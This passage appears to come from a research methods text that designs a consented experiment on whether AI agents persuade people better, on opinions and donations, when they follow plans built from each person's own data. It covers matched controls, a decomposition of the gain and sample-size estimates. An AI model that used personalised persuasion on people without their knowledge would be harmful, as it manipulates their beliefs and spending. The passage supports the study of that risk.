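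*Closed-loop cognitive state control* proposes a similar control for treatments that respond to a person's mental state. The control treatment has the same dose, content and spread of timings but doesn't respond to the person.

All three agents should provide the same amount of information. At the UK study's rate of about 0.30 points per checkable claim, an agent that made 1.4 more claims per conversation could match the gain from personal data without any planning. To prevent this, the agents could draw on one collection of checked facts and use the same number of facts and words in each message. The plans would differ in their choice of facts, order and style. This rule would hide any benefit that comes from planning when to say less.

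The gain from a person's own plan then splits into two parts:

own − generic = (own − other's) + (other's − generic)

The first bracket is the value of information about the right person. The second is the effect of following a plan made for somebody else, which could be positive if planning improves any conversation or negative if mismatches put people off. In the second experiment by Caffier and colleagues, the two parts were 2.7 and −0.1 percentage points for donations.

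With 19,500 people in each arm, the experiment would need 58,500 participants, but many of them would add only noise, because the two agents treat a person the same way if that person's own plan is identical to the generic one. Suppose the plans differ for only 30% of people. An average gain of 0.43 points then means a gain of about 1.43 points among that 30%, which an experiment could detect with about 1,750 people in each arm. To find enough of them, the researchers would have to give the questionnaire to about 17,500 people, but they would need to run only 5,250 conversations. If a person's two plans start out the same and diverge later, the software could assign that person to an arm when the plans first recommend different strategies.

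Participants could agree beforehand to talk to an AI that might use their answers to persuade them, without knowing which plan it was following, so the experiment would not need the secrecy of the Reddit study. The researchers could record opinions before the chat, immediately afterwards and a month later, along with any donation from the participant's own pay. They should ask about endorsement last, because showing people their profiles could change their later answers.
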